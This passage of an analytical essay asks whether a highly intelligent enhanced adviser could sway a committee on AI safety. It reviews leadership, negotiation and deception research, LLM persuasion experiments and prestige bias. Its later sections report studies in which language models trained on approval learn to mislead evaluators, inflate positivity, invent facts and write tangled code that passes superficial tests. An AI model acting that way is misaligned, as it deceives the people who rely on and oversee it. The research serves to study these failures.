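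Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The pattern was statistically significant for eight of the ten styles that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others or forming a strategy. The fourth model had predicted a peak at 124, and the difference was within sampling error. Antonakis and colleagues did not test the subordinates, so for this prediction they had to assume an average subordinate IQ of 106, taken from the test publisher's data on office workers. They also expected leaders of very low or very high intelligence to score worst on the styles people associate with bad leaders, but found no such effect.

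Intelligence explained little of the variation in leaders' ratings. After the analysis controlled for other personal traits, a straight-line effect of IQ accounted for about 0.5 per cent of the variation, and allowing for a curve accounted for a further 3.4 per cent. This fits a meta-analysis that Antonakis and colleagues cite, by Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), which found a correlation of .17 between measured intelligence and perceptions of a leader, equivalent to about 3 per cent of the variation.

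The study's raters described a colleague's general behaviour. They were not deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation that might turn out right or wrong. A committee could find an adviser cold and hard to like but still follow her recommendation, because it would not have to work for her. According to Scientific American's report of earlier research, groups with smarter leaders do better by objective measures, even though followers may think less of the very brightest leaders. Followers may also learn to discount their own impressions if a leader keeps getting good results.

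American presidents show a similar split between performance and popularity. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the most intelligent presidents have tended to win office by the narrowest margins, though historians have tended to rate them highly. Winning an election is closer to persuasion than a historian's rating, so this modestly supports the idea that voters resist candidates much more intelligent than they are. But elections also depend on the economy and on which party people are tired of, and there have been only a few dozen presidents.

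The type of job matters too. Antonakis and colleagues expect a higher peak among chief executives, whose work is more about tasks than about people's feelings, and think influence might even keep rising with intelligence at that level. They cite research finding that people in the top 1 per cent for intelligence are over-represented among the heads of the largest American companies. Advice on whether an AI design is safe is also highly task-oriented, so a decision body might tolerate a larger gap in intelligence than an office team would.

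### Whether the clever can simplify

Antonakis and colleagues explicitly assume that leaders do not "dumb down" what they say, because simplifying might sound condescending to the less intelligent and unsophisticated to everyone else. The comprehension limit depends on this assumption. If a very intelligent leader did simplify, and both groups accepted the result, comprehension would no longer matter, and the first model, in which more intelligence never reduces influence, would apply more widely.

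This assumption looks doubtful for an enhanced adviser. A manager talks all day to people of very different ability and cannot tailor each explanation to the listener. An adviser might have weeks to prepare for a dozen people whose backgrounds she had studied, and might be able to speak to each of them alone. If she were good at modelling her audience, she would know which steps each person could follow and which would sound patronising.

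Adults influence small children by simplifying, even though the gap in reasoning between them is much larger than 16 IQ points. A four-year-old who is told that the stove is hot and that Father Christmas is coming believes both, though only the first is true. The comparison is imperfect, since adults also have authority over children and know far more about the world. But it shows that a listener can be persuaded without following the speaker's real reasoning, and that a simple message can get across equally well whether or not it is true.

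Simplifying can make advice harder to check even when the adviser is honest. Suppose she believes a design is safe because of a 60-step argument, but tells the committee that it resembles three earlier designs that worked. The committee can understand this comparison and may find it convincing, but examining it won't reveal a mistake in the 60-step argument. Simplifying the case might therefore increase acceptance of unsound advice as much as sound advice.

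Whether more intelligent people are more persuasive therefore depends largely on whether intelligence brings the ability to read an audience. Part of that ability is recognising emotions from faces, voices and gestures. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (2019) concluded that this skill is related to intelligence but distinct from it. Reading someone's mood is only a small part of predicting what will convince him, which also requires knowing his beliefs and interests. An intelligent adviser could learn these by study, even if she could not read people intuitively.

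### Evidence from bargaining

Negotiation is a better test of persuasion than ratings by colleagues, because negotiators try to persuade each other and researchers can measure what each of them gets. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled the available studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted results, with stronger effects in the field than in the laboratory. They traced researchers' long-held belief that such differences hardly mattered to an early review based on limited data. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, still described the empirical results on individual differences as relatively weak.

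People differ consistently in how well they negotiate. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, describes a study by Elfenbein and others of nearly 150 MBA students. Each student bargained with every other member of a group of four or five, in a different exercise each time, and 46 per cent of the variation in scores came from stable differences between people. If the traits that psychologists measure predict success only weakly, then much of this skill must come from something that intelligence tests do not measure.

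It also matters whether more intelligent negotiators achieve joint gains, by finding trades that suit both sides, or gain at the other side's expense. Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, reviewed four earlier studies of general mental ability in negotiation, all of which found a small positive relationship with joint gains. A McGraw Hill negotiation textbook likewise mentions some evidence that smarter negotiators are better at spotting such trades, and links the ability to take another person's perspective to the same kind of outcome. An adviser who is better at finding plans that serve everyone gives sounder advice. Only gains at the other side's expense would suggest that intelligence helps people push through a bad deal.

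Schlegel and colleagues then ran an experiment that measured both kinds of gain. They put 130 people into pairs, one playing a recruiter and the other a new employee, and gave them 30 minutes to agree on eight terms of a job contract. Each person saw only their own table of points, and the points converted into money. The pair's interests were opposed on two terms and the same on two others. On the remaining four, each could concede what mattered less to them in return for what mattered more. Participants also took a 20-minute reasoning test and two tests of emotional ability.

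Scores on the reasoning test predicted neither the pair's joint gains nor the individual's share. Unexpectedly, recruiters who were good at recognising emotions reached deals that were worth more in total and more to their counterparts. These recruiters did not earn less themselves, but they seem to have let the other person have most of the extra value. They also came across as more cooperative and likeable.

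The experiment was too small to settle whether intelligence matters. Schlegel and colleagues calculate that it had limited power to detect standardised effects below .25, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the .17 found for leadership. They also note that earlier studies used broader tests of ability and either a more open-ended task or repeated rounds with new partners. Intelligence may help most when negotiators have to invent options or learn from experience, and an enhanced adviser working on AI safety would do both.

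Emotionally skilled people may not be generous in every setting either. *Reading your Counterpart* found that, in a buyer–seller exercise with participants from Singapore, sellers who were better at recognising facial expressions created more value and also claimed a larger share of it. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the business students in that study had more reason to compete because they were bargaining in front of classmates as part of a course, whereas their own participants saw the task as relevant to everyday life. If that is right, being able to read people helps a negotiator pursue whatever aim she has, whether that is getting on with the other person or beating him. An adviser's skill at modelling her audience would therefore not show how she would use it.

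### Being believed and detecting lies

A decision body is unlikely to catch a dishonest adviser reliably by watching how she behaves. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying, without special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They believed 61 per cent of true statements and 53 per cent of lies. That is a discrimination of eight percentage points and a ratio *a*/*b* of about 1.15, so being believed is only slight evidence that a speaker is honest.

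In a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo examined whether some people detect lies better than others. After correcting for measurement error, they found that judges hardly differed in ability, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point in the share of lies they caught. Speakers differed much more in how credible they seemed. Some seemed honest whether or not they were lying, and a liar's apparent credibility affected the verdict more than any other difference between individuals.

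Ordinary people therefore already differ in this kind of persuasiveness, and choosing better judges would do little to reduce the difference. The meta-analyses show that some people seem more honest than others, but not that more intelligent people seem more honest, so it is unclear whether enhancement would widen the difference. An adviser who could predict how each listener would interpret a pause or a glance might learn to seem honest, but some people of average intelligence learn to seem honest too.

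Most of these studies involved strangers making short statements that the judges could not check. A committee that works with an adviser for years can check her track record, ask for documents and question her colleagues. These checks do not depend on her manner, and they would presumably provide most of the committee's protection against lying. An adviser who is sincerely mistaken gives no signs of lying.

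### Beyond the range anyone has measured

Every result so far comes from people within, or not far above, the normal range of ability. The highest score in the study of managers converts to an IQ of about 146. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, so only about ten of the 171 managers would have scored above 128. The claim that very high intelligence reduces perceived leadership depends heavily on those few managers.

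It also depends on the shape of the curve. Antonakis and colleagues fitted a parabola, and a parabola that rises less and less steeply must eventually turn down. With few people beyond the peak, ratings that levelled off could look much like ratings that fell. The researchers checked that no single unusual manager had produced the result. They also found that their model predicted ratings better than a model without intelligence when both were tested on managers left out of the fitting. They still call for larger and more varied samples before anyone draws definite conclusions about the curve or its peak.

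Extending such results to an enhanced adviser gives wildly different answers. If the correlation of .17 held at every level of intelligence, an adviser seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would be about 1.2 standard deviations above it in perceived leadership, ahead of roughly 88 per cent of people. She would be fairly impressive but far from irresistibly persuasive. If the parabola found for managers held instead, she would be more than ten standard deviations below average in perceived leadership. Neither estimate is reliable, because nobody has observed how people respond to someone so much more intelligent than they are.

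The evidence is much more useful for judging advisers with an IQ of 130 or 140. People that clever do not seem to talk committees into whatever they like. A first generation of modestly enhanced adults would probably be no more persuasive, on average, than the clever people who already give advice, unless others treated them differently because of the enhancement.

Estimates for historical figures reach higher IQs, but they raise doubts about what IQ measures. In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, Simonton (2018) used IQ estimates for American presidents that researchers had derived partly from records of how early the presidents developed. These estimates correlated only moderately, at .31 to .34, with experts' ratings of presidential performance. A broader trait that Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance, which includes curiosity, wide interests, inventiveness and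 wisdom, correlated at .56. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimated IQ, between 165 and 175, but experts usually rate him only slightly above average. Thomas Jefferson's estimated IQ was lower, between 145 and 160, but he scored highest of any president on Intellectual Brilliance, and experts usually rank him in the top four.

Developers who aimed at IQ, as Benson-Tilsen expects, would have the same difficulty. Among people today, IQ correlates with some skill in reading others and with some other traits that help a person lead, but choosing a genome for its IQ variants would strengthen those traits only to the extent that they share causes with IQ. The resulting adviser might be very good at finding flaws in arguments but poor at persuading people.

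Such an adviser could still get help. Simonton assumes in his models that people can follow someone 16 points above them. If so, five intermediaries spaced evenly between a committee at 116 and an adviser at 212 could pass her reasoning down, each simplifying it for the next. She could also hire a gifted advocate of ordinary intelligence, as companies and governments do. The committee would fully understand this advocate, who would be persuasive for ordinary reasons and have no way of knowing whether the plan was sound.

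## Experiments in which one side has a large persuasive advantage

The negotiators and liars in those studies were mostly no cleverer than the people they faced. To test what happens when one side is much better at persuading, researchers need a persuader that skilled people cannot match. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the only persuaders shown to beat skilled people consistently.

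A chatbot's persuasive advantage may have nothing to do with intelligence. Some of the experiments suggest where the advantage comes from, which helps in judging whether an enhanced person would have it too.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with several kinds of skilled human persuader. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners recruited online. They released the paper in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

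In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told the listeners whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as the shift in opinion beyond that group's.

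The human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to try hard. One group was the best performers in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten policy positions they thought they could argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

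| Human persuaders | Number of people | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the other figures pool the first three. Even a lead of four or five points represents many changed minds. Among listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

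For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also pause an old conversation at any point and see what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

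Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI could therefore change people's behaviour as well as their stated beliefs, at least when the change cost them no more than a pound.

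### Speed and volume

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

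Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI won by giving listeners more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits on speed and length, and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. Listeners also rated the limited AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, while its ratings for understanding them fell only about half as far.

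The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' own count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters must have had some other strength that made up for the difference. The limits also changed both the AI's speed and the length of its messages, so the experiment cannot show how much each mattered.

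Earlier experiments give more direct evidence that information persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use a canvassing technique based on sympathetic conversation, were less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

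It is still unclear why extra claims help, and the 2026 experiments are consistent with at least three explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case. Listeners might instead treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case a committee could partly protect itself by asking which claims the conclusion depends on. Or most claims might have no effect, and a longer list might just be more likely to include the one that convinces a particular listener. If so, an adviser who could predict which claim that was would need only one, and being limited to human speed would hardly make her less persuasive.

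### False claims worked as well as true ones

Listeners in the 2026 experiments were very poor at noticing when a persuader got facts wrong. An automated system checked the persuader's claims against the web, and listeners rated how much they thought their partner had lied or made things up. This rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and listeners felt they had learned just as much from them.

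This suggests that, for listeners like these, a false claim is about as useful to a persuader as a true one. If a sound case and an unsound case were equally full of claims, the ratio *a*/*b* would then be close to 1. The result is not a direct measure of discrimination, though, because the persuaders were arguing about policies, which have no agreed right answer, and someone can support a good policy with bad facts.

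False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. In one part of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information. Compared with a model told to use facts and evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive for the same amount of information. The danger is that a persuader who needs a lot of material will use whatever is available, true or false, and the listener will not filter out the false claims.

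The persuasive effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Fading was slower in the 2025 experiments, where 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month.

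A committee that votes on the day of the presentation would be subject to the full effect, while one that waits six months might be influenced very little. But an adviser would normally be present throughout those six months and could repeat her case each time the effect faded. The 2026 experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### Knowing the listener

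If persuasive power came mainly from modelling the audience, a persuader should do much better when it has information about its listeners. Researchers have tested this by giving language models personal details about the people to be persuaded.

The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or the language model GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81 per cent higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than when they debated a person who lacked it. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

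That 81 per cent combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the personal information. Without the information, GPT-4's estimated advantage over people was 22 per cent, which could have been chance. The effect of the information alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* published in September 2026 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. By the corrected estimate, the information raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal information or with none.

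The 2025 experiments with 76,977 people measured the benefit of personalisation much more precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. In the simplest, they gave the model the listener's initial opinion and written explanation of it. For the other two, they trained a model on conversations that included such explanations and nine demographic and political facts about the listener. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and none of the methods ever added as much as one point. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times the average for personalisation.

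Other results on personalisation are mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of written appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of them, and messages personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. An adviser who misjudged her audience might therefore be more persuasive if she did not tailor her case.

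These experiments measure only what a file on the listener adds to a conversation, which is one part of audience modelling. A chatbot without the file can still read each reply and adjust its next message. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than when listeners read a 200-word message it had written. Some of that advantage may have come from adapting to the listener, though a conversation can also include more information.

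*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared o3, an OpenAI model, with people. People did better in a tightly controlled task that required reasoning about what a target knew and wanted. But when the task was more like ordinary persuasion and the targets were real people, o3 matched or beat the human persuaders, while making fewer appeals to what the targets knew or valued. Apparently, a persuader can be very effective without being especially good at understanding the listener's mind.

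A better understanding of the listener might still help a persuader. Giving a persuader six demographic facts about a stranger is a poor test of what an enhanced adviser could do after weeks of studying a committee's members. Tailoring may also have less effect on political opinions, since people have heard many of the arguments before. But the experiments do count against the idea that a little personal information makes a persuader irresistible.

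### Rewarding whatever convinces

An adviser who was simply more intelligent might be both more persuasive and more often right. In a rough parallel from the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave language models of very different sizes the same training in conversation. Larger models, which are generally more capable, were more persuasive and made a higher proportion of accurate claims.

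The researchers then made some of these models more persuasive without making them larger. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Telling the most persuasive models to argue with information reduced accuracy more. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. In the combination of conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

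The comparison suggests that greater ability does not necessarily make a persuader less truthful, but pressure to persuade can. An enhanced adviser would be under that kind of pressure, whatever her intelligence, if her position depended on how often the decision body accepted her recommendations.

Researchers had already studied this pressure in language models trained on human approval. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model might learn to make its answers look correct instead of making them correct. They used questions with known answers so they could measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

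In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Training increased the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the form of training, but made the models barely more accurate.

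The evaluators' false positive rate, *b* in the earlier formula, rose from 41 to 65 per cent for wrong answers about the passages under one form of training, and from 47 to 70 per cent under another. For faulty programs it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. Under the first form of training, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers about passages, which is worse than chance. Some of the trained models' arguments included invented statistics. Some of the faulty programs were so tangled that evaluators gave up trying to understand them and relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

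Later work cast doubt on the explanation for this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The program that scored the answers did not receive the passages. With no way to learn to answer correctly and no reward for doing so, the model could only learn to sound convincing.

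Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model showed no sign of becoming more convincing at the expense of being correct. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, but the original effect still did not return, so the original result seems fragile. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment probably exaggerated how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

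The criticism applies more to the explanation of the result than to the result itself. The human evaluators were paid more for correct judgements, yet they accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. The flaw in the experiment also resembles the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. If neither the adviser nor the decision body can find out whether a plan for controlling superintelligence is sound, the adviser cannot learn from approval how to produce sound plans, but she can still learn which plans people like.

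Newer studies have found similar effects with other kinds of training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after training for user satisfaction. After training, the models made positive claims in 85 per cent of cases where the truth was unknown, up from 21 per cent, and in 68 per cent of cases where it was unfavourable, up from 12 per cent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models trained to win votes increased their vote share by 4.9 per cent but produced 22 per cent more disinformation, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

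Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played a prosecutor, who had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Before training, one of the prosecutors could raise a sceptical juror's probability of convicting from 10 per cent to about 59 per cent; after training, it could raise it to about 96 per cent. With sceptical jurors, the prosecutors invented about one fact per trial before training and more than six afterwards.

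Some honest techniques, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The prosecutors were rewarded for success whether or not it was honest. They also became worse at recognising invented facts when the researchers questioned them, particularly mid-trial. This would be like a human adviser arguing for so long that she no longer noticed which parts of her case she had made up. But the juror was a language model too, and might fall for things that a person would not.

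Wei and colleagues reduced the problem most by combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few examples of honest argument and a penalty for dishonest methods. The penalty required a judge that could compare every claim with the complete list of evidence. A decision body could do this for an adviser's claims about published experiments, but it would have no such list for a claim about how an untested AI system will behave.

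### What would carry over to an enhanced person

An enhanced adviser would still type and speak at human speed. She might know more than the debaters and prepare better, but she could not make 37 factual claims in a 14-minute typed conversation. When the AI in the 2026 experiments had to write like a person, it was only as persuasive as the debaters, even though it had more general knowledge than any of them. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that an enhanced person would have the same lead in conversation that the AI had at full speed.

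This limit applies mainly to what an adviser can compose on the spot. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not even type while they waited for a reply. A real adviser could spend months on a 300-page report with thousands of claims. Unlike the AI's listeners, the committee could read it slowly, but it too would face far more material than it could check. Capping the length of submissions would address this problem directly.

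The human persuaders also differed surprisingly little from one another, with a standard deviation in persuasive effect of only about 0.7 points within each group. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, someone seven standard deviations better than the average elite debater would shift opinions by about 13 points, roughly what the AI achieved. If intelligence correlates with persuasive skill only as weakly as it does with perceived leadership (.17), being seven standard deviations more intelligent would add less than one point. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the people tested. But if great persuasive talent were common among clever people, some sign of it should have appeared among 56 of the world's best debaters.

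The differences between the groups were larger, with elite debaters shifting opinions by 3.6 points more than random members of the public. The debaters had been selected, trained, paid more and given time to prepare, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to ability. An enhanced adviser would probably have these other advantages too.

The listeners resembled real decision-makers less than the persuaders resembled enhanced advisers. They were members of the public talking to a stranger, and little depended on their answers. A decision body would have files, staff and weeks to think. A staff member who spent ten minutes on each of 37 claims could check them all in about six hours, which is reasonable before an important decision. Knowledge of the subject protected listeners only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0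 among less-informed ones.

Familiarity could make an adviser more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people one already knows can be unusually effective, so their results may not apply to trusted persuaders. An adviser who had worked with a committee for years would have its trust as well as her arguments. But warmth does not always persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

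Each listener also decided alone, whereas members of a committee can tell each other what they have noticed. If each of twelve members independently had a 10 per cent chance of spotting a particular error, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them would. The members' chances would not be independent, however, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the others too. Having more members would help most when they knew about different things, and least when none of them could spot the error.

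## Experiments on deference to authority and prestige

In the chatbot experiments, listeners did not know whether they were arguing with a person or a machine, so the speaker's reputation could not affect them. A committee would know a lot about an enhanced adviser before she spoke, and might already have decided how far to trust her. Researchers have measured the effect of reputation by changing only the name attached to a piece of work.

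### Why people defer to the successful

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) propose an influential theory that people grant others prestige in exchange for access to their skills. They argue that natural selection favoured people who could identify the most successful members of their group and copy them. Copying works best up close and over a long time, so learners also evolved a readiness to flatter and please the people they wanted to learn from. Prestige therefore differs from dominance, which rests on force or threats.

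Copying successful people is usually sensible. A young hunter may not know which of the best hunter's habits matter for hunting, so he does well to copy many of them, including some that make no difference. Copying goes wrong when he also adopts the best hunter's views on how to treat a fever. He can save more effort by deferring to whomever other people defer to, but reputations can then grow without new evidence. Once ten people defer to someone, an eleventh may join in only because the ten did, like a follower of Goldman's guru.

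An enhanced adviser's reputation, like the hunter's, could spread from problems whose answers people can check, such as proofs, to those they cannot. Some of the resulting trust would be reasonable, because general intelligence helps with most intellectual work, but the committee would learn nothing about her aims from a record of correct proofs.

### The same work under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at a real journal. The paper under review was a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42. The editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all. Smith and Inoua had not posted a draft anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who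 had written it.

The main comparison uses the 313 reports from people who had agreed to review the paper before they saw any name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These reviewers were researchers, much better able to check the work than a lay committee, yet the author's name affected how they judged its contents. About a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with nearly three-fifths of those who saw Smith's. Huber and colleagues liken this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of others. They think personal loyalty is an unlikely explanation, since few of the reviewers can have known Smith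 and he would not have learned who they were.

A laureate's name is evidence of a paper's quality, because he has probably been careful with parts of the work that nobody else can see, and one could defend the reviewers for that reason. But an editor can look up an author's record herself, and she asks reviewers for what she can't learn from it. If their verdicts already reflect the author's reputation and she then weighs it too, she counts it twice. A decision body could easily make the same mistake if it sent an enhanced adviser's plan to a panel that knew whose plan it was.

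The experiment used only one manuscript, so it cannot show whether a famous name makes reviewers worse at telling good work from bad. Showing Smith's name instead of no name multiplied the odds of avoiding a rejection by about 3.2. For a rough idea of what a similar effect could do to advice, suppose a committee accepts 70 per cent of sound recommendations and 20 per cent of unsound ones from an unknown adviser, and that a great reputation multiplies the odds of acceptance by 3.2 for both kinds. The committee would then accept 88 per cent of a renowned adviser's sound recommendations and 44 per cent of her unsound ones. The gap between the two rates would narrow only from 50 to 44 percentage points, but an unsound recommendation would be more than twice as likely to be accepted.

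The result also depends partly on who agrees to review. When the invitation named Smith as the author, 39 per cent of those who replied agreed to review the paper, compared with 29 per cent when it named Inoua. Reviewers who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper more leniently than those who learned his name later. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, Inoua's disadvantage relative to an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage still was.

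Across a whole conference, the effects look smaller. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) gave each paper submitted to a computer science conference four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 if the paper had a famous author, by 1.58 if it came from a top university and by 2.10 if it came from a top company. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that these advantages were equivalent to improving the paper's quality by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. They had assigned reviewers to the two groups at random, but reviewers then requested papers, and those who could see names preferred papers from top institutions. Some of the difference may therefore come from which reviewers received which papers.

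Tomkins and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Okike and others submitted an invented study to an orthopaedics journal under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and reviewers who saw the names judged it more favourably than those who did not. Rebecca Blank, however, assigned 1,498 economics papers to review with or without the authors' names, and authors at top institutions did not do significantly better when reviewers knew who they were.

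In the most notorious of these studies, Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers, replaced the authors' names and institutions with obscure invented ones, and sent them back to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and peer review is erratic enough to account for some of the rejections. The organisers of a machine-learning conference put a sample of papers through two parallel reviews and found that a second selection would have accepted only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers accepted in the first.

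Withholding names may help less than these results suggest. According to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), double-blind review reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed more about the same paper. The extra disagreement is not necessarily a loss. If reviewers agree partly because they have all seen the same famous name, a decision-maker who already knows the name learns less from their agreement than she might think. People can also often guess who wrote something. Hill and Provost, whose work Tomkins and colleagues cite, wrote software that identified who had written anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time for very prolific authors. If there were only a handful of enhanced advisers in the world, a committee could probably identify them without software.

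### When the argument is too hard to follow

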